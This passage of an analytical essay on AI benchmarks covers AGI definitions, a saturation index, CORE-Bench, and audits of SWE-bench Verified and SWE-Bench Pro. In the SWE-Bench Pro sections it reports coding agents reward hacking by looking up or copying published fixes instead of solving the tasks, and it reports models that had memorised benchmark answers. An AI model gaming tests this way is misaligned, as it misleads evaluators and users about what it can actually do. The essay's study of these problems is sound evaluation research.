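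*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines a simplified version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition it considers, only the one based on task performance supports the claim. These verdicts are tentative because the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring. According to the paper, the argument is vulnerable because the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests the demanding standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, who require all ten abilities, while the claim requires only "many" tasks.

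The two sides mostly agree about what the models can do but disagree about whether general intelligence requires all the main human abilities or only a wide range of them. More benchmark results won't settle this disagreement unless a system does well enough on everything to meet both standards.

### Fix the definition, name it or drop the term

Hendrycks and colleagues want everyone to use one unchanging definition, because they think AGI has become "a constantly moving goalpost". A fixed definition would keep scores such as 27% and 57% comparable, but only if others adopt it. Their list gives a point for a sense of rhythm, for example, which a company that sells AI for office work has little reason to care about.

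Another approach is to accept that the disagreement will last. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy and art, whose proper use competent speakers endlessly dispute. Calling a country a democracy usually praises it as well as describing it, so people who agree on all the facts about the country can still disagree about the label. "Intelligence" also combines description with praise. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the dispute over AGI is similar enough to Gallie's cases that we shouldn't expect evidence about capabilities to end it.

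The fit isn't perfect, because Gallie thought that the parties to such a dispute share an exemplar, an original case that they all accept. For AGI the obvious exemplar is the human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general at all. They say that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, since ordinary computer programs easily beat him. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis is describing an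 idealised brain rather than a real one.

If the concept is contested, anyone who claims that AGI has arrived, or is far off, should have to say which definition they are using. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* would add questions about who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who checks it and who may revise it. These questions matter because money can depend on the verdict, as it did in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. A company could still pick the definition that suits it, but outsiders would be able to see that it had done so.

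Others would stop using AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the term creates an illusion of consensus, and that researchers should pursue more specific and more varied goals. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the term with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. This resembles Chollet's definition, but doesn't use humans as the standard for progress.

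Unlike the ten-ability list, the replacement has room for abilities that no human has. But Goldfeder and colleagues reject the charter's definition partly because the set of tasks to test keeps growing, and their own definition has a similar problem. A system may learn chess quickly and plumbing slowly, so someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights. They count only useful tasks, but leave others to define "useful".

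Naming the definition seems the best of the three approaches, because it works even if nobody agrees on anything else. It may also make the term unnecessary in many cases. A buyer learns more from hearing that Fable 5.2 matched a paid professional on 41.3% of a set of freelance projects than from hearing whether it is an AGI.

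## Sixty language benchmarks: how saturation is measured and what predicts it

On a saturated benchmark, the leading models all score about the same, so a buyer usually can't use their scores to choose between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a numerical measure of saturation, calculates it for 60 language benchmarks, and looks for features that predict saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on one debatable choice in the formula.

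### From GLUE to MMLU

GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine tests of language understanding. Its makers kept the test data private and reported a single score, a plain average of the nine results according to *State-of-the-Art*, an article on benchmarking culture. They then released the harder SuperGLUE, where systems soon passed the human level. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, appeared in 2020. Several leading models now score above 90% on it. OpenAI published no MMLU score for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published none for Claude Opus 5.

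*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns against inferring too much from such gaps, because a developer may also leave out a benchmark to save money or to present a model favourably. Indian models have some of their strongest published results on MMLU, but the leading developers no longer publish MMLU scores, so a buyer can't compare the two, whatever the reason for the omission.

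*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) was the first large survey of the pattern. It plotted how the record score changed over time on 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. About half the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, too few to show much of a trend. The researchers sorted 1,079 curves from benchmarks with enough data by shape. The record rose fairly steadily in 460 of them, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed flat for a long time before jumping suddenly in 241.

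A curve can go flat because systems have reached the benchmark's ceiling, because researchers have lost interest in it, or because the technology is stuck. The cause matters because declaring a benchmark finished while its curve is flat can be a mistake, as it would have been before each of the 241 late jumps.

### How Akhtar and colleagues chose the sixty

Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear scoring rules and an up-to-date leaderboard. They found two more candidates by searching highly cited papers. They then added benchmarks of scarce types, such as multilingual ones, so that they could compare types. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old, and 23 researchers recorded their features.

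The sample therefore represents benchmarks that developers and researchers still use. It lacks most of the old benchmarks that people abandoned after saturation, so the share of saturated benchmarks could be higher among all benchmarks than in the sample.

### The saturation index

Under the paper's definition, a benchmark is saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. If they are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC as an example of stagnation, because systems did badly on it for years before a breakthrough.

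The index uses the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, an estimate of how much the gap would vary by chance if the benchmark had used different questions of the same kind. R is the gap divided by SE. If the two models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. S falls to 0.37 when the gap is one standard error and to 0.02 when it is two. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" when S is at least 0.9, "high" from 0.7, "moderate" from 0.3, "low" from 0.01, and "very low" below that.

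The standard error depends on the scores and on m, the number of items that count:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

In ordinary statistics, m would equal n, the number of items in the benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n by default. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they worried that with the full n, the biggest ones would look unsaturated mainly because of their size. The drawback is that a benchmark with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22.

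Suppose the best model scores 80.9% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth best scores 78%. The gap is 2.9 points, or about 14 questions.

| | Default: m = √500 ≈ 22.4 | Every item counts: m = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 12.1 points | 2.6 points |
| R | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| S | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Label | Very high | Low |

Nothing about the models or the questions differs between the two columns. The same thing happens to the five examples that Akhtar and colleagues work through. The last column of this table repeats their calculation with every item counted:

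| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | S, default | S, every item counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.01 (very low) |

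In a sensitivity check, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root of n with the full n. The ranking of the 60 benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of them (18.3%) kept the same label. Comparing the first model with the third instead of the fifth left 48.3% with the same label. They argue that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label and that the order is what matters. The index is a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by saturation, but the figure of 29 out of 60 is much less reliable. Using the full n lowers S wherever there is a gap, so that figure could only fall.

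The default is probably too pessimistic. The paper treats two models as statistically alike if the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, the first and fifth models are 11.4 points apart. That gap is 1.23 standard errors under the default, so the two models would count as alike, even though the paper describes this benchmark as separating the leading models well. When every question is counted, the gap is 8.7 standard errors.

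Even using the full n may overstate the noise, because all the models answer the same questions. An easy set raises all their scores, so it affects the gap between them less than the scores themselves. But neither version accounts for differences in how leaderboards run the models, which Akhtar and colleagues list among the weaknesses of their data.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a new record is an improvement or a lucky run.

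### The best score so far is not a ceiling

The index tests only the first of the two conditions for saturation. Akhtar and colleagues rarely had a reliable estimate of a benchmark's true ceiling, so they used the best score any model had achieved. The best model is then at the ceiling by definition, whether it scores 99% or 30%.

The saturation index can't distinguish a benchmark where the top models are close to the maximum score from one where they are bunched well below it. MATH-500 and LiveBench, for example, both have "very high" saturation. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, which left little room for improvement, but they scored only about 79% on LiveBench. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnated, which they could tell only by looking at the scores themselves.

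Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, used the index to look for tasks that no model can do perfectly. On mathematics benchmarks with high saturation, the best scores were all nearly perfect. On most writing benchmarks, the top models also scored close together, but well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that good writing depends partly on the reader's taste, which no instruction can fully specify, so the real ceiling is below 100%. That is plausible, but the scores would look the same if models had stopped improving at writing for a while. A better test would be to have several people grade the same texts, because if they often disagreed, no model could satisfy all of them.

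*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) uses a simpler definition, under which a benchmark is saturated when more than half the tested models exceed 80% accuracy. The paper compares how well 41 models work out what a user wants. On SNIPS, which has only seven possible answers, 32 of the 41 exceeded 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but did very badly elsewhere.

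This rule would not have counted LiveBench as saturated when its best models were at 79%. But it can count a benchmark as saturated when most models score between 81% and 99% and are spread out enough for the benchmark to rank them well. The result also depends on the choice of models, since adding a dozen weak ones could reduce the share scoring above 80% to less than half.

### What predicts saturation

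Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate. When they analysed all the features together, a benchmark's age and number of items had the most consistent effects, but the evidence for each is weaker than it first appears.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but this trend on its own was not statistically significant. Age became a more reliable predictor only in a regression that also included size, popularity, format and other features. The regression explained 88% of the variation in the index, but a close fit is not very impressive with so many features and only 60 benchmarks.

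Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks are more saturated because developers have had longer to optimise their systems for them, but acknowledge that their data can't establish this. An older benchmark was also written to challenge weaker systems, so it would saturate even if no developer optimised for it.

The effect of size is partly built into the formula, so the correlation is not an independent finding about how benchmarks age. In the example above, a benchmark with 50,000 items instead of 500 and the same scores would have an index of 0.56 instead of 0.94. The advice to use more items is still sound, because a larger benchmark can detect smaller differences.

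The other comparisons mostly found no effect:

| Feature | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private test data | 4 private, 56 public | No meaningful difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No meaningful difference |
| Questions built from templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference |
| More than one language | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Multilingual ones less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
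| Popularity | Citations and mentions in developers' reports | No significant link once age is taken into account |

Four private benchmarks are too few to firmly support the paper's conclusion that private test sets don't prevent saturation. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Private test sets are meant to stop systems from training on the answers, and they can do that even if scores still bunch together because the systems have learned the skill.

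Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation somewhat better than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that had stayed unsaturated despite years of use, but the first version of ARC-AGI has now saturated.

Regular updates don't necessarily prevent saturation either. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both had high saturation by the paper's default measure, even though their makers keep adding new questions, mainly to avoid contamination. New questions of the same difficulty keep contamination from inflating the scores, but they don't necessarily spread the scores out.

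### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark is valid and tests a clearly defined skill, saturation near the ceiling means that the leading systems have mastered the skill. This is good for a buyer who needs a model to do grade-school arithmetic, because they can choose the cheapest of the leading models. Saturation is a problem when the models still differ in ways that matter but the benchmark is too small, too easy or too narrow to reveal them. Akhtar and Reuel consider a saturated benchmark with known faults to be the worst case, because people may wrongly assume that it has settled the question about the capability.

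Telling these cases apart requires evidence of validity, which is often missing. Bean and colleagues selected benchmarks from 46,114 conference papers, with some help from an AI model. They found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and that the makers of 27% had chosen at least some items because they were easy to obtain.

Such items can be unrepresentative in unexpected ways. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. Bean and colleagues warn that a model's results on AIME wouldn't predict how it copes with larger numbers. Their own judgements also varied between reviewers, whose agreement on the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

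One practical check is to write new items that test the same skill in a different setting. If the leading models do as well on these as on the original items, their high scores are more likely to reflect mastery.

### CORE-Bench after saturation

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to CORE-Bench Hard and also looks for other things a saturated benchmark could measure. CORE-Bench Hard gives an AI agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper. The agent must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

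CORE-Bench saturated suddenly. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the maintainers' standard harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. When the maintainers checked its wrong answers by hand, they found that eight were right and that one task was impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The corrected score was 95%. The best agents had scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few had got far enough to run into these faults.

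Nadgir and colleagues then examined the agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. They repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a revised total of 39. One agent solved all 39, and several others missed only one. The best agents also scored close to 100% on 19 further tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. This suggests that the skill carries over to new fields, though 19 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate drop in performance.

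Nadgir and colleagues used Akhtar and colleagues' test, with its default setting, to show that the top five agents were statistically indistinguishable. With only 39 tasks, the test is so lenient that it would not distinguish an agent that solved all 39 from one that solved 25. Their conclusion still holds because the leading agents were only one task apart.

The saturated benchmark could still distinguish agents in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex was as accurate as GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting but cost about 60% less. Scores also depended on the harness. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting solved 95% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and 51% in the benchmark's own. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in each of two harnesses but had different weaknesses in each, with results differing on 12 of the 39 tasks.

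In repeated runs, the agents also judged their own work poorly. They succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing would, so a scientist couldn't use it to decide which results to check.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether an agent helps people reproduce results from papers. Five of the researchers worked on 20 papers, with an agent in 25 sessions and without AI in another 25. The sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long. The real difference may be larger, because five of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. But the researchers were participants in their own study and knew when they had an agent. Nobody had independently verified the results treated as correct, so the experiment is better evidence that agents save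 time than that they get the answer right.

### Which requirement to give up

These extra measurements help people who want to use existing systems, but finding out whether the next model can do something harder requires a new benchmark. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argues that the usual way of designing one no longer works. Designers used to write text-only problems that were easy to grade, took human experts no more than several hours, and could be solved better by those experts than by AI. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these requirements, although this takes more time and money.

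The cheapest way to make a benchmark that current models find difficult is to use tasks that aren't purely text. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part first appears. The best models answered correctly about 40% of the time. Benchmarks of this kind may not stay difficult for long. Epoch AI suggested that ARC and other games might belong in this category, and four months later GPT-6 Astra had nearly mastered the ARC games.

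Longer tasks could include a series of card games in which a player has to improve from one game to the next, or writing a compiler as good as the ones programmers already use. Longer tasks cost more to run and aren't necessarily harder for AI. Epoch AI's colleagues found that AI already seemed able to complete some software projects that might take people weeks.

If designers give up easy grading, they can use work that people already know how to judge. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and Epoch AI proposes similar judging by law reviews and short-story competitions. This would make the tasks more realistic, but disagreements between judges would add noise, and the judges couldn't grade thousands of entries for every new model.

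The last option is to set problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI has collected open mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. There is no human score for models to match on these problems, but they may distinguish poorly between models, because all models score the same on a problem that none of them solves. Once a solution is public, later models may have seen it in training.

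Optimisation problems avoid much of this difficulty. For example, a designer can measure how fast a system can make a program run, and keep recording improvements after the system has beaten the best human solution. Even a small improvement raises the score, so models' scores can differ before any model reaches the human level. The program's speed may still have a limit, but the designer doesn't have to know it in advance. Of Epoch AI's suggestions, this one seems the most resistant to saturation, although it suits only skills whose results can be measured on an open-ended scale.

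## SWE-bench: one coding test that erred in both directions

Most programming consists of fixing bugs and adding features, and checking whether such a change is correct is harder than timing a program. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, checks changes with automated tests that programmers wrote for their own projects. It became the standard measure of AI coding ability and went through two major revisions. OpenAI recommended both revisions, then withdrew its support for both in 2026. The tests had rejected a lot of correct work and accepted work that was incomplete or copied.

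### How an item works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its items from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report faults there as "issues". Developers submit solutions as pull requests, and each project's maintainers decide whether to merge them into the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass.

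One item comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue complains that the login code queries the database even when there is no username to look up. The item works like this:

1. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
2. It edits the code without seeing the original solution or the tests.
3. The benchmark runs two sets of tests on the result. One set used to fail and should now pass, which shows that the issue is resolved. The other set passed all along and should still pass, which shows that nothing else has broken.
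4. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

The original developer solved this issue with two lines of code. On average, a solution changes 33 lines in a project of 438,000. The best model in the 2023 paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items.

Ideally, the tests would accept every correct solution and reject all others. But developers wrote them to check one particular solution, often after a discussion that the AI system never sees.

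### Verified: removing the impossible items

In an item from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user asks why a function ignores one of its settings. The tests require the function to display a warning in the exact wording the developers chose while discussing the pull request. The issue doesn't mention a warning, so a system has almost no chance of passing.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt, made with the creators of SWE-bench, to remove such items. A team of 93 developers reviewed 1,699 items, with three reviewers for each, and dropped any item in which even one reviewer found a serious fault. This eliminated 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining items. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. The new set was somewhat easier overall, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty,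 so the original had understated what the models could do.

The reviewers rated two kinds of fault that make scores too low: vague issues and tests that reject valid solutions. If a test was too weak, they could only mention it in a comment. Yet according to *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), two studies of the original benchmark found that many successes depended on weak tests or on issues that gave away the solution. Without those successes, the scores fell by more than half. SWE-bench had both overstated and understated ability, and Verified mainly addressed the understatement.

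### An honest ceiling near 84%

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists submissions to the Verified leaderboard, including a GPT-4 system that scored 22.4% in April 2024 and a Gemini system that scored 77.4% in November 2025. Progress then slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and asks whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test items.

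OpenAI selected 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** insist on a detail of the original solution. In an item from pylint, a program that checks code, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a solution that works perfectly but uses another name fails.
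- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for things that the issue doesn't ask for. In an item from sympy, an algebra program, the original developer had fixed three faults at once. The issue describes one of them, but the tests check all three.
- **Other flaws (5.1%)** fit neither description.

About 82 of the 138 items were therefore faulty, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no honest solution can pass them, the highest possible score is 83.6%, less than three points above the best score of 80.9%. Most of the gap between that best score and 100% would then come from faulty items, rather than from problems that AI systems couldn't solve.

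The ceiling is an estimate, because OpenAI described the faulty items as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a system might occasionally guess a name like `get_annotation`. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, which would put the ceiling near 41%, about half of what the best system had already scored.

Epoch AI had earlier judged SWE-bench Verified's error rate to be relatively low. That can be true of the whole benchmark even if most of the tasks that systems keep failing are faulty. As with CORE-Bench, the flaws mattered most once systems had solved nearly all the sound tasks.

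### How to detect contamination

GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, so its training data apparently included information about the fix from a later version of the project.

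OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every item in Verified. GPT-5 had the item's description, solution and tests, and 15 turns to draw the details out of each model. One AI judge rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models had memorised at least some of the material. When Gemini received only the identification number of a Django item, it reproduced details of the issue and the fix word for word. Claude quoted a comment from another project's code.

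The probe shows that contamination exists but not how much it raised the scores. OpenAI didn't publish how many items each model had memorized, and a model that can recall a fix when prompted might have solved the problem without having memorized the fix.

Researchers can also look for contamination by comparing results. Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2, when shown the right files, solved 4.87% of issues from before 2023 and 4.23% of newer ones. They took this as a good sign, but with scores that low, the comparison could hardly have detected a modest effect. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a stronger comparison, in which models reproduced SWE-bench solutions far more often than similar code from outside the benchmark. If the models were only good at predicting what programmers write, they should have done about equally well on both.

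Memorized solutions help most on the faulty items. A system that hasn't seen the solution has no way to determine that the tests require the name `get_annotation`, but one that has seen it can supply the name. The faulty tests therefore understated the ability of systems that hadn't seen the solutions and gave an advantage to those that had.

### Pro: broken items that systems passed

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released the previous September. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 items from 41 projects, with 731 of the items public. The public items come from projects whose licences the designers expected to deter AI companies from training on the code. The average solution changes 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 items in Verified need only one or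 two lines changed. To prevent narrow and wide tests, people added to each item a list of requirements and any names the tests required.

These precautions weren't enough. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the public items had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the items were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 items, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4%). Engineers working in groups of five counted 249 (34.1%). In one example, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

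Some of the rise in scores did not come from better models. Scale Labs put the top models at around 23% when SWE-bench Pro came out, but Deng and colleagues' revised results give 41.8% for GPT-5, which already existed then. Even a single model's score varies with the set-up. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, gives GPT-5.4 50.5% in one harness and 54.7% in another, while OpenAI reported 57.7%.

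The 80.3% is also too high for the flaws to have acted as a simple ceiling. If 30% of the items are broken, a system that solved all the others would score 70%, so at least ten points must have come from broken items. The same calculation with each of the two counts gives:

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken items | 200 | 249 |
| Sound items | 531 | 482 |
| Items solved at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
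| Broken items solved, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken items whose main fault was weak tests | 30 | 69 |

Weak tests, which pass incomplete solutions, are one explanation. But by either count, there are too few items with weak tests to explain all the broken items the system solved, unless many others had weak tests as a secondary fault. This is possible, because the engineers often found several faults in the same item.

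Copying is another explanation, and there is strong evidence for it. The fixes are public, and many test set-ups let the AI system find them online or in the project's stored history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an investigation by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. An AI auditor read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts and concluded that the model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the score of an older model, Opus 4.6, changed by less than a point. Opus 4.8 could evidently solve most of the items it had looked up, but some of its lead over older models came from being better at finding answers.

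A copied fix passes even the narrowest test, because the developers wrote the test for that fix. This may explain how scores rose above a limit suggested by another audit. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, had an AI judge check solutions to 30 randomly chosen Pro items. According to VentureBeat, the tests had rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If those rates held for every system, one that truly solved a share p of the items would on average score:

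0.76 × p + 0.085 × (1 − p)

A weak system that solved 10% would score about 15%, and a strong one that solved 80% would score about 63%. The two errors would cancel out for a system that solved about 26%. The tests would therefore overstate weak systems and understate strong ones, making the difference between them look smaller. Even a perfect system would score only 76%, unless it copied. The exact figures matter less than the pattern, because thirty items is a small sample and Datacurve had a product to promote.

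### Pro after the repairs

In October 2026, researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI published *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired 391 of the 731 public items and discarded 89. This is about twice OpenAI's estimate, but the figures aren't comparable, because many of the repairs were small changes to the grading files. When the researchers rewrote an instruction, an engineer who had never seen the item had to solve it from the new text alone.

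In most of the defective items they listed, 403 in all, the main defect could make correct work fail. In 56 it gave away the solution or let incomplete work pass, and the other 21 fit neither group. Copying, by contrast, raised scores. In an earlier round of the repairs, one model had copied the published solution on 351 of the items it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those once the researchers blocked GitHub.

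After the items were repaired and internet access was blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining items. Each item was solved by at least one system, so the ceiling is now close to 100%, although the systems may still remember some fixes from training. The best systems have saturated the new version, but it can distinguish weaker ones. The lowest score was 87.2%, and scores on a subset of 51 hard items ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%.

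### Would a maintainer accept it?

Maintainers may reject a solution that passes every test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review AI solutions to Verified items. It estimated that they would refuse to merge about half of the solutions that had passed the tests, after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Four maintainers reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder, and many of the rejections were for code that didn't work properly, not for poor style. METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the systems can do because, unlike human developers, they had no chance to respond to feedback.

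FrontierCode bases its scores on maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of well-known projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers specify which flaws would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these flaws scores zero, and the rest earn points for qualities such as readability. The benchmark also checks whether the system changed more code than it needed to, and whether the tests it wrote detect the original fault. At launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

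In one task, the system has to create a single function for displaying warnings and use it throughout a program. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same message either way, but the solution scores zero. If someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each long warning will go there.

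SWE-bench was meant to accept any solution that works, so OpenAI counted it as a flaw when SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected working code. FrontierCode rejects some working code on purpose. It uses the same name, "coding ability", for a different construct that includes writing code other people can maintain. This is closer to what an employer wants from a programmer, but it also depends more on the taste of individual maintainers.

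Cognition's second version of the benchmark, described in its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), adds more conditions that the instructions don't state but that a system should be able to infer, such as fixing the same fault wherever else it occurs. This resembles a wide test, except that a competent programmer should be able to work out the requirements from the instructions and the existing code. Nobody could guess the exact wording of scikit-learn's warning, but a careful programmer would look for a second copy of a fault. Some cases will fall in between, and outsiders can't easily check how Cognition handled them because it kept the original tasks private to avoid contamination. The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one because the tasks are larger and the standards stricter.

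### Do companies retire tests when rivals lead?

When OpenAI dropped Verified, The Decoder suggested a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are. There is more reason to suspect such a motive with Pro. The score-comparison website Wombatech attributes the 80.3% to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, GPT-5.5's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Opus 4.8. OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same week.

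There is also good evidence against the suspicion. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro in mid-June, weeks before OpenAI did, because some systems had copied solutions. OpenAI had recommended Pro only five months earlier. In its report on Verified, OpenAI acknowledged that it first noticed contamination in its own models. Most importantly, Scale AI had a strong interest in defending Pro, but its researchers helped repair or discard 480 of the items. OpenAI didn't lead on the new version either, where GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%, behind two Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

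The flaws were real, so critics can plausibly fault OpenAI only for which tests it examined and when. A company whose model leads has little reason to look for faults in the test. For the Verified audit, OpenAI reviewed items that its own model often failed, which works well for finding tests that reject correct work but poorly for finding tests that accept bad work. Including a random sample of solved items would have helped to correct this imbalance.

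Other companies have the same conflict of interest. Cognition sells coding agents and ranks its own model, SWE-2, on FrontierCode. But the revision of the benchmark moved SWE-2 down from third to sixth among the eight models in Cognition's comparison. Cursor also published an unfavorable result for its own model, whose score on Pro fell from 74.7% to 54.0% without access to the fixes.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each item. He proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail, including the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers and a separate score on the cleaner items. Rivals could then dispute individual verdicts, and anyone could recalculate the ranking without the broken items to see who gained.

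## FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam: when the answer key is wrong

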